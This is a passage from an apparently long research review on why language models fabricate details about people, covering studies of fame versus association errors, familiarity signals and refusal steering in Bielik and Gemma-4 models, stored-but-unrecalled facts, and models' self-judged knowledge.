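The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, such as whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little time to reason, answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it then chose the wrong scientist. This suggests that the model makes many of its errors despite having the facts. The 61% is probably somewhat inflated, though, because a model that guessed on two yes-or-no questions would get both right a quarter of the time.

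Models do not seem to simply favour famous names. Hu and colleagues measured fame by combining the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.30% of the questions. Every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest, whereas a simple preference for famous names should have led to more.

| Model and setting | Errors when the wrong scientist is more famous | Errors on other questions |
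|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 17.40% | 34.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 4.57% | 8.83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.69% | 41.25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 8.92% | 13.16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 1.84% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 2.45% | 4.24% |
| GPT-5.2, less reasoning | 9.48% | 15.37% |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 8.20% | 13.52% |

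Models could still be drawn to famous scientists, but they have also learned more about them, including facts that rule them out. Einstein may be a tempting answer, but almost any model can recall that he won a Nobel Prize. Another of the study's results fits this explanation. When a model got only one of the two separate questions right, it made more errors if it had missed the fact about the wrong scientist than if it had missed the one about the right scientist. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rates were 46% and 32%, respectively.

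These half-known cases also offer a better test of whether fame attracts the models, because the model's own facts don't settle the choice. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose the more famous scientist in 45.9% of them. The researchers compare such figures with 50%, but that isn't quite the right baseline, because the more famous scientist is usually the wrong answer and the model was right 63.3% of the time. If fame had no influence, and the wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of these cases too, the expected share would be:

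$$0.633 \times 0.387 + 0.367 \times 0.613 \approx 0.47$$

The observed share is close to this, so there is still no sign that fame attracts the model.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from associations between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award, an institution or a field. In their mathematical account, the model chooses between a common but wrong association and a rarer one that fits the question. Suppose the wording of the question can strengthen or weaken each association by a factor of at most $B$. Under their other assumptions, the model chooses the wrong association if it was more than $B^2$ times as common in training (nine times if $B$ is 3). The account is plausible, but they didn't measure any associations, because they had no access to the models' training data. They suggest this explanation mainly because fame didn't explain the errors.

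### Fame in a free answer and in a forced choice

Ni and colleagues connect errors with popular answers, while Hu and colleagues find fewer errors when the wrong answer is famous. Most of the difference probably comes from the task. A model that answers freely has to produce one city out of thousands, which favors cities that appear often in its training text. In the scientist questions, both names are already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to pick an obscure scientist from a long list of candidates.

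A model also has a lot of information about famous people and places. This helps it rule out Einstein, but doesn't help it work out that a little-known player was born somewhere other than Chicago. The forced choice also doesn't let the model decline to answer, and Hu and colleagues say their study doesn't cover open-ended fabrication caused by missing knowledge.

The studies also compare different things. When DeepSeek answered without reasoning, the wrong scientist was more famous in 57% of its errors. That is slightly less than expected, because the wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of all the questions. By Ni and colleagues' measure, though, 57% would look like a pull towards popular answers, since it falls well within their range of 40 to 70%. Without a similar baseline for free answers, it is uncertain how much of the popularity pattern is a real preference.

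The results don't conflict, but they also don't establish that associations matter more than popularity in free answers. Counting shared articles doesn't settle the question, because a film's director and its producer may both appear in the same article. Haiku's false answer for Andrej Karpathy was the ImageNet paper, which is famous in his field and also closely linked to his own work, so either popularity or association could explain it. To separate the two, researchers could ask the same model for papers by lesser-known deep-learning researchers who never worked on ImageNet. If it kept giving that title, popularity within the field would be enough to explain the choice. If the false titles instead matched each researcher's own topics, associations with the name would be the main influence.

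## Recognising a name without knowing the person in Bielik models

Testing whether a model recognises people before it can describe them accurately requires measuring both for the same people. Brzezinka (2026) did this in July 2026, in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, using Polish chat models from the Bielik family with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The 7-billion version is a cut-down copy of a larger Bielik, so it isn't quite a regular step in size.

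The test used 42 well-known, 42 obscure but real and 42 invented names for each of four types, which were athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The prompts were in Polish and followed the pattern "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka recorded each model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before it began to answer. Recording a few tokens after the name should reduce the effect of rare strings of letters, which can disturb the activity at the name itself whether or not the model knows the person.

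### Concentrated and spread-out activity

Brzezinka started from an analogy with physics. Recalling something stored might strongly activate a few neurons, while guessing might spread weaker activity over many. To test this, he took the activity $a_i$ of each neuron inside an MLP layer and converted it to a share of the total:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

He then summarised the shares in two ways, as the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the spectral entropy $S$:

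$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2 \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

When a few neurons account for most of a layer's activity, the IPR is high and the entropy is low. One divided by the IPR is roughly the number of neurons that are substantially active. Here are three invented layers with four neurons each.

| Activity | Shares | IPR | 1/IPR | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
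| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.39 |

Both measures rank the last layer as the most spread out, but they rank the first two differently. The IPR depends mostly on the largest share, while entropy gives more weight to the small ones. This is one reason one measure can separate known from invented names better than the other in the same model.

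For each model, Brzezinka reported whichever measure and layer separated the names best. Picking the best of many options inflates the result, so he shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the whole selection each time. The 95th percentile of the resulting AUROCs was about 0.70 to 0.71, which is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

The physics analogy has weaker support than the detector. Brzezinka counted separation in either direction, so a high AUROC shows that the groups differ but not that known names produce more concentrated activity. The results also depend on how he capped extreme values. In the smallest model, one layer's entropy separated the athletes with an AUROC of about 0.94 when he capped the top 1% of values and 0.51 when he capped the top 5%, although other layers still separated them well. A trained linear probe, which doesn't rely on either measure, separated known from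 invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

### Recognition comes before accuracy

In all four models and all four types of name, the better of the two measures separated known from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Brzezinka also sampled five answers about each athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the answers about the 42 well-known athletes.

| Bielik model | AUROC, better measure | AUROC, probe | All five answers correct, strict | All five correct, lenient | At least three correct, lenient |
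|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 19 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 34 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

The lenient rubric required the right identity and sport and no invented major achievement, but it allowed omissions and answers that hit the length limit. The strict grader made no allowance for either, and the software marked an answer wrong whenever it couldn't read the verdict, so the strict counts of correct answers are probably too low.

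The smallest model distinguishes famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet it gave at least one unacceptable answer about 36 of the 42 famous ones. Accuracy improves steeply with model size, while the familiarity signal stays about the same. This contrast looks sharper than it should, because telling Lewandowski from a person who doesn't exist is much easier than giving five faultless answers. Recognition is also close to its maximum in the smallest model, so the test can't show whether it improves further in larger ones. But the gap between recognition and accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of rubric.

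### Famous athletes as partly known people

The 4.5-billion-parameter model gives the clearest examples of partly known people. Its probe had an AUROC of 1.000, so all 42 famous athletes scored as more familiar than all 42 invented ones. But the model gave five acceptable answers for only 16 of the famous athletes. It recognises the other 26 names but sometimes describes the people wrongly. When small Bielik models fail the strict grading, they usually identify the person correctly but add a false achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The Gemma 2 study couldn't examine this combination of recognition and false detail.

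The question doesn't ask about championships, though. The model could have replied only that Lewandowski is a Polish footballer, but it added a false title to that correct answer. The study doesn't establish whether the model lacks his real honours or has stored them but failed to retrieve them. An acceptable answer on another attempt doesn't settle this, because it may have left his honours out.

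Familiarity can't have suppressed refusal in these cases, because Bielik hardly ever refuses and invents details about unfamiliar people too. Brzezinka had another Claude model check all 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people. It found one hedged answer and two refusals, both from the largest model and neither about a famous athlete. So a chat model can invent details about people it recognises without familiarity having to override a default refusal.

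The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it can't fully explain Bielik's behaviour. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused in all five answers for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. A smaller Gemma-4 model didn't consistently refuse for anyone. Brzezinka attributes Bielik's behaviour to its training, which seems right, since Bielik's internal activity distinguishes the groups at least as well as Gemma-4's does.

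### Obscure names and long names

A model might separate famous names from invented ones because the invented names are longer or odder. Token count alone separated the famous and invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.681 in the two smaller models and 0.612 in the two larger ones, which use a different tokenizer. So length explains part of the difference, but far from all of it.

The obscure athletes are a better control than the invented ones because their names are real. The better of the two measures separated them from famous athletes with scores of 0.971 to 1.000, just as well as it separated the invented ones. In the two larger models, token count was almost useless for telling obscure athletes from famous ones, scoring 0.518.

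The measures separated obscure athletes' names from invented ones at 0.699 in the smallest model and up to 0.824 in the 7-billion-parameter one. Choosing the best layer could produce about the first figure by chance, but not the second. If the signal reflected only familiarity, and the models had never encountered the obscure athletes, the two groups of names should look alike. Either the models are slightly familiar with these athletes, or part of the signal comes from unusual spelling.

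The signal also extends beyond athletes. A probe trained on athletes, writers or musicians worked almost perfectly on the other two groups, with an AUROC of at least 0.985. Transfer from people to cities was worse at first because the prompts asked "who" about people and "what" about cities. Once Brzezinka used the same question for writers and cities, a probe trained on writers separated known from invented cities almost perfectly.

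### Familiar names with wrong answers

Among the 42 famous athletes, neither familiarity measure reliably identified those the model described wrongly. Brzezinka made eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, varying the model and the cut-off for a correct answer. The better measure scored between 0.68 and 0.78, and the probe between 0.58 and 0.93. The 0.93 came from the largest model, which described only nine athletes wrongly. Since shuffled labels can reach 0.7 even with twice as many names, most of these scores aren't convincing. Cheang and colleagues had similar trouble with associated hallucinations.

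Brzezinka suggests that semantic entropy is better at detecting wrong answers. This method groups several answers to the same question by meaning and measures how much they disagree. It scored up to 0.87, but that test included all 126 athletes, while the familiarity measures faced only the 42 famous ones. In the largest model, 19 famous athletes counted as correct under the strict grading and 23 as wrong, and the other 84 athletes were obscure or invented. Suppose a detector measured nothing but familiarity. It would rank about 97% of the obscure and invented athletes correctly against the 19, and do no better than chance on the 23:

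$$\frac{84 \times 0.97 + 23 \times 0.50}{107} \approx 0.87$$

That matches the best score for semantic entropy, so the result doesn't show that disagreement between answers reveals false details about people the model recognises.

### Familiarity as a matter of degree

Famous and invented names are two extremes, and most people fall between them. In a follow-up, also from July 2026, Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish people and cities and divided each type into ten equal groups by page views on Polish Wikipedia. He added 240 invented names and tested twelve chat models from four families. For each model, he trained a probe to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names, then checked whether the probe's score rose with popularity among the real names.

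| Family | Models | Correlation between familiarity score and page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | about 0 to 0.11 |

PLLuM's developers trained existing models further on Polish text, so each PLLuM model can be compared with its original. The correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo to 0.28 in its PLLuM version. Exposure to Polish text therefore seems to matter more than model size, which made little difference within Qwen3.

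Brzezinka concludes that familiarity is graded. Average familiarity does rise with popularity, at least in the Polish-adapted models, but this could happen for two reasons. The model might have an intermediate level of familiarity with each person, or it might recognise each name fully or not at all, with more recognised names in the popular groups. Researchers could distinguish these by checking whether individual scores in a middle group cluster at the two ends. The difference matters for partly known people because, if recognition is all or nothing, a reserve player with a few hundred mentions could look as familiar as a star.

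Accuracy also rises with popularity. Bielik-11B's answers were correct 6% of the time for the least popular tenth of people and 68% of the time for the most popular tenth. The familiarity score helped to predict errors even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the type of name. Familiarity therefore gives some information about accuracy across the whole range from obscure to famous people, but it is little help in predicting which famous people a model will describe wrongly.

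The signal doesn't depend much on the language of the question either. A probe trained on Polish questions kept 96 to 101% of its AUROC on English questions, and transfer from English to Polish worked equally well. But these tests reused the names from training. With new names, the Bielik probes still kept 98 to 100%, while the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74 to 93%.

### Steering Gemma-4-12B in both directions

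Because Gemma-4-12B sometimes refuses, it can show whether familiarity affects refusal. Brzezinka subtracted the average activity for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones, and added the resulting direction $d$ at layer 30:

$$x^{\mathrm{new}} = x + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}}\,d$$

Here $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the model's vector, 3,840 is how many numbers it contains, and $d$ has length one. At $\alpha = 8$, the added vector is about 13% as long as the model's vector. At $\alpha = -24$, it is about 39% as long and points towards unfamiliarity. These changes are much smaller than in the original Gemma 2 experiments, although the Bielik experiments applied them at every position in the text.

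Steering at a strength of −24 raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. At a strength of 8, the model stopped refusing questions about obscure and invented athletes, which it had refused 81% and 64% of the time without steering. Fluent answers about these two groups rose from 27% to 100%, so the model invented biographies for people who don't exist. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal, and at high strengths they only disrupted the text.

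This result strongly supports the idea that a familiarity signal can suppress refusal even when the model lacks the facts. In Gemma 2, by contrast, turning up familiarity had barely lowered the refusal rate. However, Brzezinka used a single direction running from unfamiliar to familiar, so the experiment can't distinguish a familiarity signal that suppresses refusal from an unfamiliarity signal that promotes it. He also built the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, and he notes that steering at every position doesn't show that this signal normally affects whether the model answers.

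The unsteered answers provide some evidence that it does. The famous athletes whom Gemma-4-12B refused to describe were mostly those with the least familiar internal activity. One of the concentration measures identified them with an AUROC of 0.955, although there were only seven. Among obscure and invented athletes, the same signal hardly predicted refusal, but activity in later layers did. A second direction, at layer 44, cut refusals for these athletes from 73% to 36% and had no effect on famous ones. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising the name and declining to answer may be separate stages.

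Refusal in this model depends on more than familiarity. In the larger dataset, it refused 52 to 64% of prompts about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of prompts about cities. It seems to be especially likely to refuse biographical requests.

### Abstaining when a name is unfamiliar

A developer could make a model like Bielik abstain by adding an external check that measures how familiar a name is to the model before it answers, and declines if the score is too low. Brzezinka tested this on 320 names per model. A quarter were invented, and the rest came equally from the ten popularity groups. He sorted the names from most to least familiar and calculated the error rate if the model answered only the first name, the first two, and so on. He then averaged these rates. Sorting the names at random would, on average, leave the error rate unchanged.

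| Model | Errors when it always answers | Average errors, familiarity probe | Average errors, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| PLLuM-12B | 92% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 92% | 94% |

The table leaves out Gemma-4-12B because the grader counted many of its refusals as correct answers. In the other three models, the familiarity probe did about as well overall as semantic entropy. The probe required no generated answers, while semantic entropy required five per name. But on average, most answers were still wrong.

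Page views might have worked just as well as the probe. Brzezinka says that the probe beat a check based only on popularity in Bielik-11B, but gives average errors of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for the popularity check. Lower is better, so either the numbers are swapped or the popularity check did better.

The check would decline more often for less famous people, a risk the paper's ethics statement mentions but doesn't measure. Going roughly by Bielik-11B's accuracy, declining 100 questions about the least popular tenth would withhold about 6 correct answers and 94 wrong ones. Most people in that group would probably be better off, since a refusal does them less harm than a false biography. Declining the same number of questions about the middle groups would withhold more correct answers, because the model is right more often there and could have learned facts about people whose names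 look unfamiliar.

The familiarity check also prevents few errors about people the model recognises. About 32% of Bielik-11B's answers about the most popular tenth of people were wrong, and the check would let most of these errors through, including the false championship titles. Other attempts to reduce fabrication have the same problem.

### Refusals and biographies across 36 models

The Bielik and Gemma-4 results come from a few open models and mostly Polish names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, also from July 2026, tests 36 models from Western and Chinese developers on the names of 4,685 people, software projects, papers and other entities. Each prompt gives a name and a short description, such as a person's job and field, and asks the model to reply "unknown" if it doesn't recognise the name. The paper introduces a score called NameRank, which is the share of models that state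 at least one specific, correct fact that is hard to guess and not in the prompt.

Every prompt invited the model to decline, but the models still split, as mentioned earlier, between those that often refused and those that always wrote a biography. Of the answers that weren't refusals, 84,518 showed real recognition and 43,831 did not. If these counts cover every model and every name, the remaining 40,000 or so responses were refusals, so when the models showed no knowledge, they still answered slightly more than half the time. Not all of those answers were fabrications, since some may only have restated the description in the prompt, and the counts aren't limited to people.

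NameRank is good at detecting when a model knows nothing about a person. Invented people scored at most 0.02, and the few points they earned came mainly from smaller open models. But NameRank can't measure how often models invent details about people they partly know, because one correct fact is enough to count as recognition. A biography with the right employer and three false prizes would pass. The 84,518 successful answers probably include many like this.

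In a separate test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose which of two names they knew more about. Across 684 pairs with one invented name and one that the model knew, the models chose the invented name only once. Each model's ranking correlated with how many of the 36 models knew a name (0.72 to 0.76), but had almost no relation to how well that model had described the names it knew. The evidence on description quality is weak, because the quality scores came from one answer per name and depended on how detailed the reference answer was. If the finding holds, asking a model how much it knows about someone would help to expose invented people, but not false details about a famous person.

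## Facts that are stored but not recalled

When a model recognises a person but gets a fact about them wrong, it may still have the right answer stored. It could have learned the reserve basketball player's school from a single newspaper profile, and a question that gives only his name may not be enough to retrieve it. Yu and colleagues found signs of this in three open models, which made many errors even though the right answer had appeared internally at the end of the name. The same could be true of the false paper title that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for Andrej Karpathy.

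A familiarity signal can't distinguish a missing fact from one that is stored but not recalled, because the name can look familiar in both cases. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases by asking for the same fact in several ways. Their method uses only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-5.

### Testing whether a fact is stored

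Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages about people and all kinds of other topics. Each fact links two things, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for whichever comes later in the text, here the bassist. A reverse question asks for the one that comes first, so it names Paterson and asks for the band.

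To test whether a model has stored the fact, the researchers show it the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question placed after the same text. Both tasks resemble the conditions in which the model probably learned the fact. The model has to answer immediately, which makes it harder to work out the answer from other facts.

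The model answers every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers. The grade for a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. A fact counts as encoded, or stored, if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the Wikipedia text. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions without that text. Two of these are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in a conversational style.

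Suppose a model correctly completes the passage about the band Love and Money seven times out of eight. It names Paterson six times out of eight when asked each direct question, but names the band only twice out of eight when asked each reverse question. The fact then counts as encoded but not known.

The researchers ran the four questions with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, and the table gives the share of facts in each class for seven of them.

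| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled, even with thinking | Stored and recalled only with thinking | Stored and recalled directly | Not stored but answered with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
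| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored 98% and 95% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 26% and 34%. In the smaller Gemma models, missing facts are the bigger problem.

Larger Gemma 3 models appear to recall a greater share of the facts they have stored. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the 1B model directly recalls about 6% of its stored facts, the 4B model 24% and the 27B model 47%. Yet they conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the 27B model mainly because it has stored so many more facts.

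The figures for recall failure also need careful reading because the definition of "known" is strict. If GPT-5 can name the bassist but not the band, the fact counts as a failure. Questions about a person's school or birthplace are usually direct questions, and GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored. The remaining 17% or so is roughly half the failure rate under the full definition.

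The test for storage can be wrong in both directions. A passage of about 100 words could help a model guess an answer it had never learned, although the researchers selected facts that are hard to guess. Gemma 3 1B passed the test for only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away, but a stronger model may guess better. A model that fails the test may still have stored the fact, since another prompt might produce it.

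Testing on Wikipedia facts also favours the models, because developers rely heavily on Wikipedia for training text. A partly known person may not have a page there at all, so the 95 to 98% figure is weak evidence of how much these models have stored about a reserve player who appears mostly in match reports.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Rare facts are harder to recall even when a model has stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. When it answered without thinking first, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. So when this model gets an obscure person's details wrong, the person's obscurity is weak evidence that the model never stored them.

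Reverse questions are also harder. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of its stored facts, about nine percentage points lower than for direct questions. Earlier research named this pattern the "reversal curse" because a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer which thing is B. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers offered four possible answers, and for 9 of the 13 models the reverse questions were then slightly easier.

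Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the link in both directions and fail only to produce the answer. That is plausible, but a multiple-choice question can also be easier for other reasons. A model shown Love and Money next to three other bands could reject the others, or recall the direct fact once it sees the band's name. Neither requires a link from Paterson to the band.

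A model may fail to recall a partly known person when the user starts from that person's achievement. For example, it may give the right club when asked which one a coach founded, but the wrong coach when asked who founded the club.

### What extra reasoning recovers

In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and less than 20% of the facts that failed the storage test. It also helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

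It isn't obvious why reasoning should help with a question that needs only one fact, such as where Oasis played their first show. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might make the eight answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, such as where the band formed and which clubs were in that city. Or it might bring up related information that makes the stored answer easier to retrieve.

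If thinking only added variety, the model would be right at least once on more questions but wouldn't be right more consistently. Both measures improved in the models trained to think. The gain was much larger for stored facts, which suggests that thinking helps the model retrieve facts rather than infer them. This doesn't rule out inference, because a model that lacks one fact about a band probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it. The measured gains are also slightly too high, because the classes count facts that a model knows only with thinking and ignore those it knows only without it.

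Telling an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't work as well. In Gemma 3 models, it raised the chance of getting at least one right answer across several attempts but made the models less consistent. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions and found that they don't reason as well as they can by default when recalling facts, although reinforcement learning can teach them to do it better. Developers mostly train reasoning on mathematics and code, where the useful steps differ from those that help with recall.

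### Asking a model whether it can answer

If a model could tell which facts it can retrieve, it would know when to answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking models, "Can you answer this question correctly?" They turned the response into a score:

$$J(q) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, $J$ is 0.75. The researchers compared this score with whether the model's actual answer was right.

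They then looked for the layers that produce the judgement, using Meng and colleagues' method of activation patching, or causal tracing. They corrupted the subject of the question, then restored one vector at a time and measured how much of the model's original judgement each one recovered.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the effect peaked at layers 20 and 21, a little over two-thirds of the way through. It stayed there across six versions of the judgement prompt, including some that replaced "yes" and "no" with numbers or letters. Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar late peak. Because Meng and colleagues had linked facts to layers about a third of the way through GPT-2, Fu and colleagues suggest that the judgement is an assessment of the model's knowledge and not part of recall.

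The comparison is weaker than it looks because the early site in GPT-2 is at the end of the subject's name, while the late effect in Qwen2.5 is mostly in the tokens after the question, just before the model responds. Meng and colleagues also found a late effect just before the answer when the model was recalling a fact. In Fu and colleagues' tests, restoring the question itself had most of its effect in early and middle layers. A late peak may therefore show only where the model forms any response, whether it is "yes" or "Paris". A fairer test would trace the answer and the judgement in the same Qwen2.5 model, on the same questions and at the same positions.

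### Training facts and judgements separately

Training a model on either recall or judgement often improves the other less, which is better evidence that the two abilities can be separate. Fu and colleagues trained copies of each model on factual answers, on yes-or-no judgements, or on answers and then judgements. The table gives the AUROC of $J$ for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Before training | After training on facts | After training on judgements | After facts, then judgements |
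|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.732 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.784 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.777 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.717 | 0.735 |

Training on facts raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 12 percentage points but made the judgements worse in six of the seven models. Training on judgements improved them in every model and changed the share of correct answers by at most three points, except in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, where it fell from 20% to 6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on facts mostly changed weights in the early and middle layers, while training on judgements mostly changed weights in the late layers.

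Judgement training doesn't always work. In two Llama 2 models, the AUROC stayed at 0.5 after either kind of training, even though the models had learned new answers.

Before any of this training, most of the larger models overestimated how many questions they could answer. Qwen2.5-32B was the best at ranking questions it could answer above those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.819, but it still judged that it could answer 62% of the questions it got wrong. It judged that it couldn't answer only 8% of the questions it got right.

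More capable models have a similar bias. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models general-knowledge questions and, in a fresh conversation, asked whether they knew the answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Claimed to know | Wrong when it claimed to know | Right when it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 12.3% | 54.0% |
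| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 4.4% | 81.8% |

These figures imply that GPT-5.2 claimed to know about 77% of the questions it got wrong, Gemini 3 Flash 88% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 53%. The last column implies that if Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused whenever it judged that it didn't know, more than four in five refusals would have withheld a correct answer. Its judgements are somewhat informative, since it was right more often when it claimed to know, but its claim not to know is poor evidence that it lacks the answer.

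### The comparison with human memory

People also fail to recall things they have learned. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, someone is confident that they know a word or name but can't produce it, and often recalls it by thinking of related things. Calderon and colleagues compare this with stored facts that a model recalls only after reasoning. They also cite the psychologist Joseph Hart's 1965 work on the feeling of knowing, in which people who can't recall an answer often predict that they would recognise it. The researchers compare this with models that pick the right answer to a reverse question from a list but can't produce it unaided.

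The second parallel leaves out the feeling of knowing. Hart's subjects made predictions about their own memory, whereas the models in that experiment only answered questions. Fu et al. and Park et al. come closer because they asked for a judgement and compared it with the answer.

Psychologists have proposed that people infer the feeling of knowing an answer from clues rather than reading it directly from memory. Park and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Asher Koriat and Ravit Levy-Sadot on how two heuristics for this combine. With the cue-familiarity heuristic, people feel that they know an answer because the words in the question are familiar. With the accessibility heuristic, they feel that they know it because a lot of related information comes to mind, whether or not it is right.

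These two heuristics resemble the two accounts of fabrication described earlier. A familiar name that suppresses refusal acts like a familiar cue. Chicago, which comes up readily for Barack Obama but isn't his birthplace, acts like accessible but misleading information.

Fu and colleagues found some behaviour of this kind in a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to make better judgements. They took 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. The average judgement was 0.413 when its wrong answers varied widely and 0.808 when it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. However, only 31 questions fell into the second group, and the overall correlation was weak (0.24). A consistent wrong answer seems to make the model more likely to claim that it knows.

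In another test, they placed short texts before 1,460 questions, after removing any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average judgement $J$ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| True related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| False related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

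False sentences on the right topic raised the judgement more than true ones did, but slightly lowered accuracy. Unrelated words lowered the judgement by even more than the false sentences raised it, but accuracy didn't fall. The judgement therefore depends heavily on whether the surrounding text seems relevant, which is a poor guide to whether the model will answer correctly.

Park and colleagues tried to rule out cue familiarity with a set of fictional facts. They taught a small Qwen2.5 model half of the questions and answers, then used ordinary trivia to train it to judge its own knowledge. Its judgements about the fictional facts also improved, from 0.20 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 is guessing and about 1 is moderate. But the model answered about half of the fictional questions correctly after learning half of them. If the test included both halves, a model would also have done well by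 only detecting which questions were familiar.

The comparison with people is only about function. Fu and colleagues use "feeling of knowing" to mean a yes-or-no output that may or may not match the model's accuracy, and they make no claim about experience. They trained the judgement directly on whether answers were right, which isn't how psychologists think the human feeling arises. They also didn't run the cue tests on an untrained model for comparison. Calderon and colleagues also don't claim that models recall facts by human-like processes.

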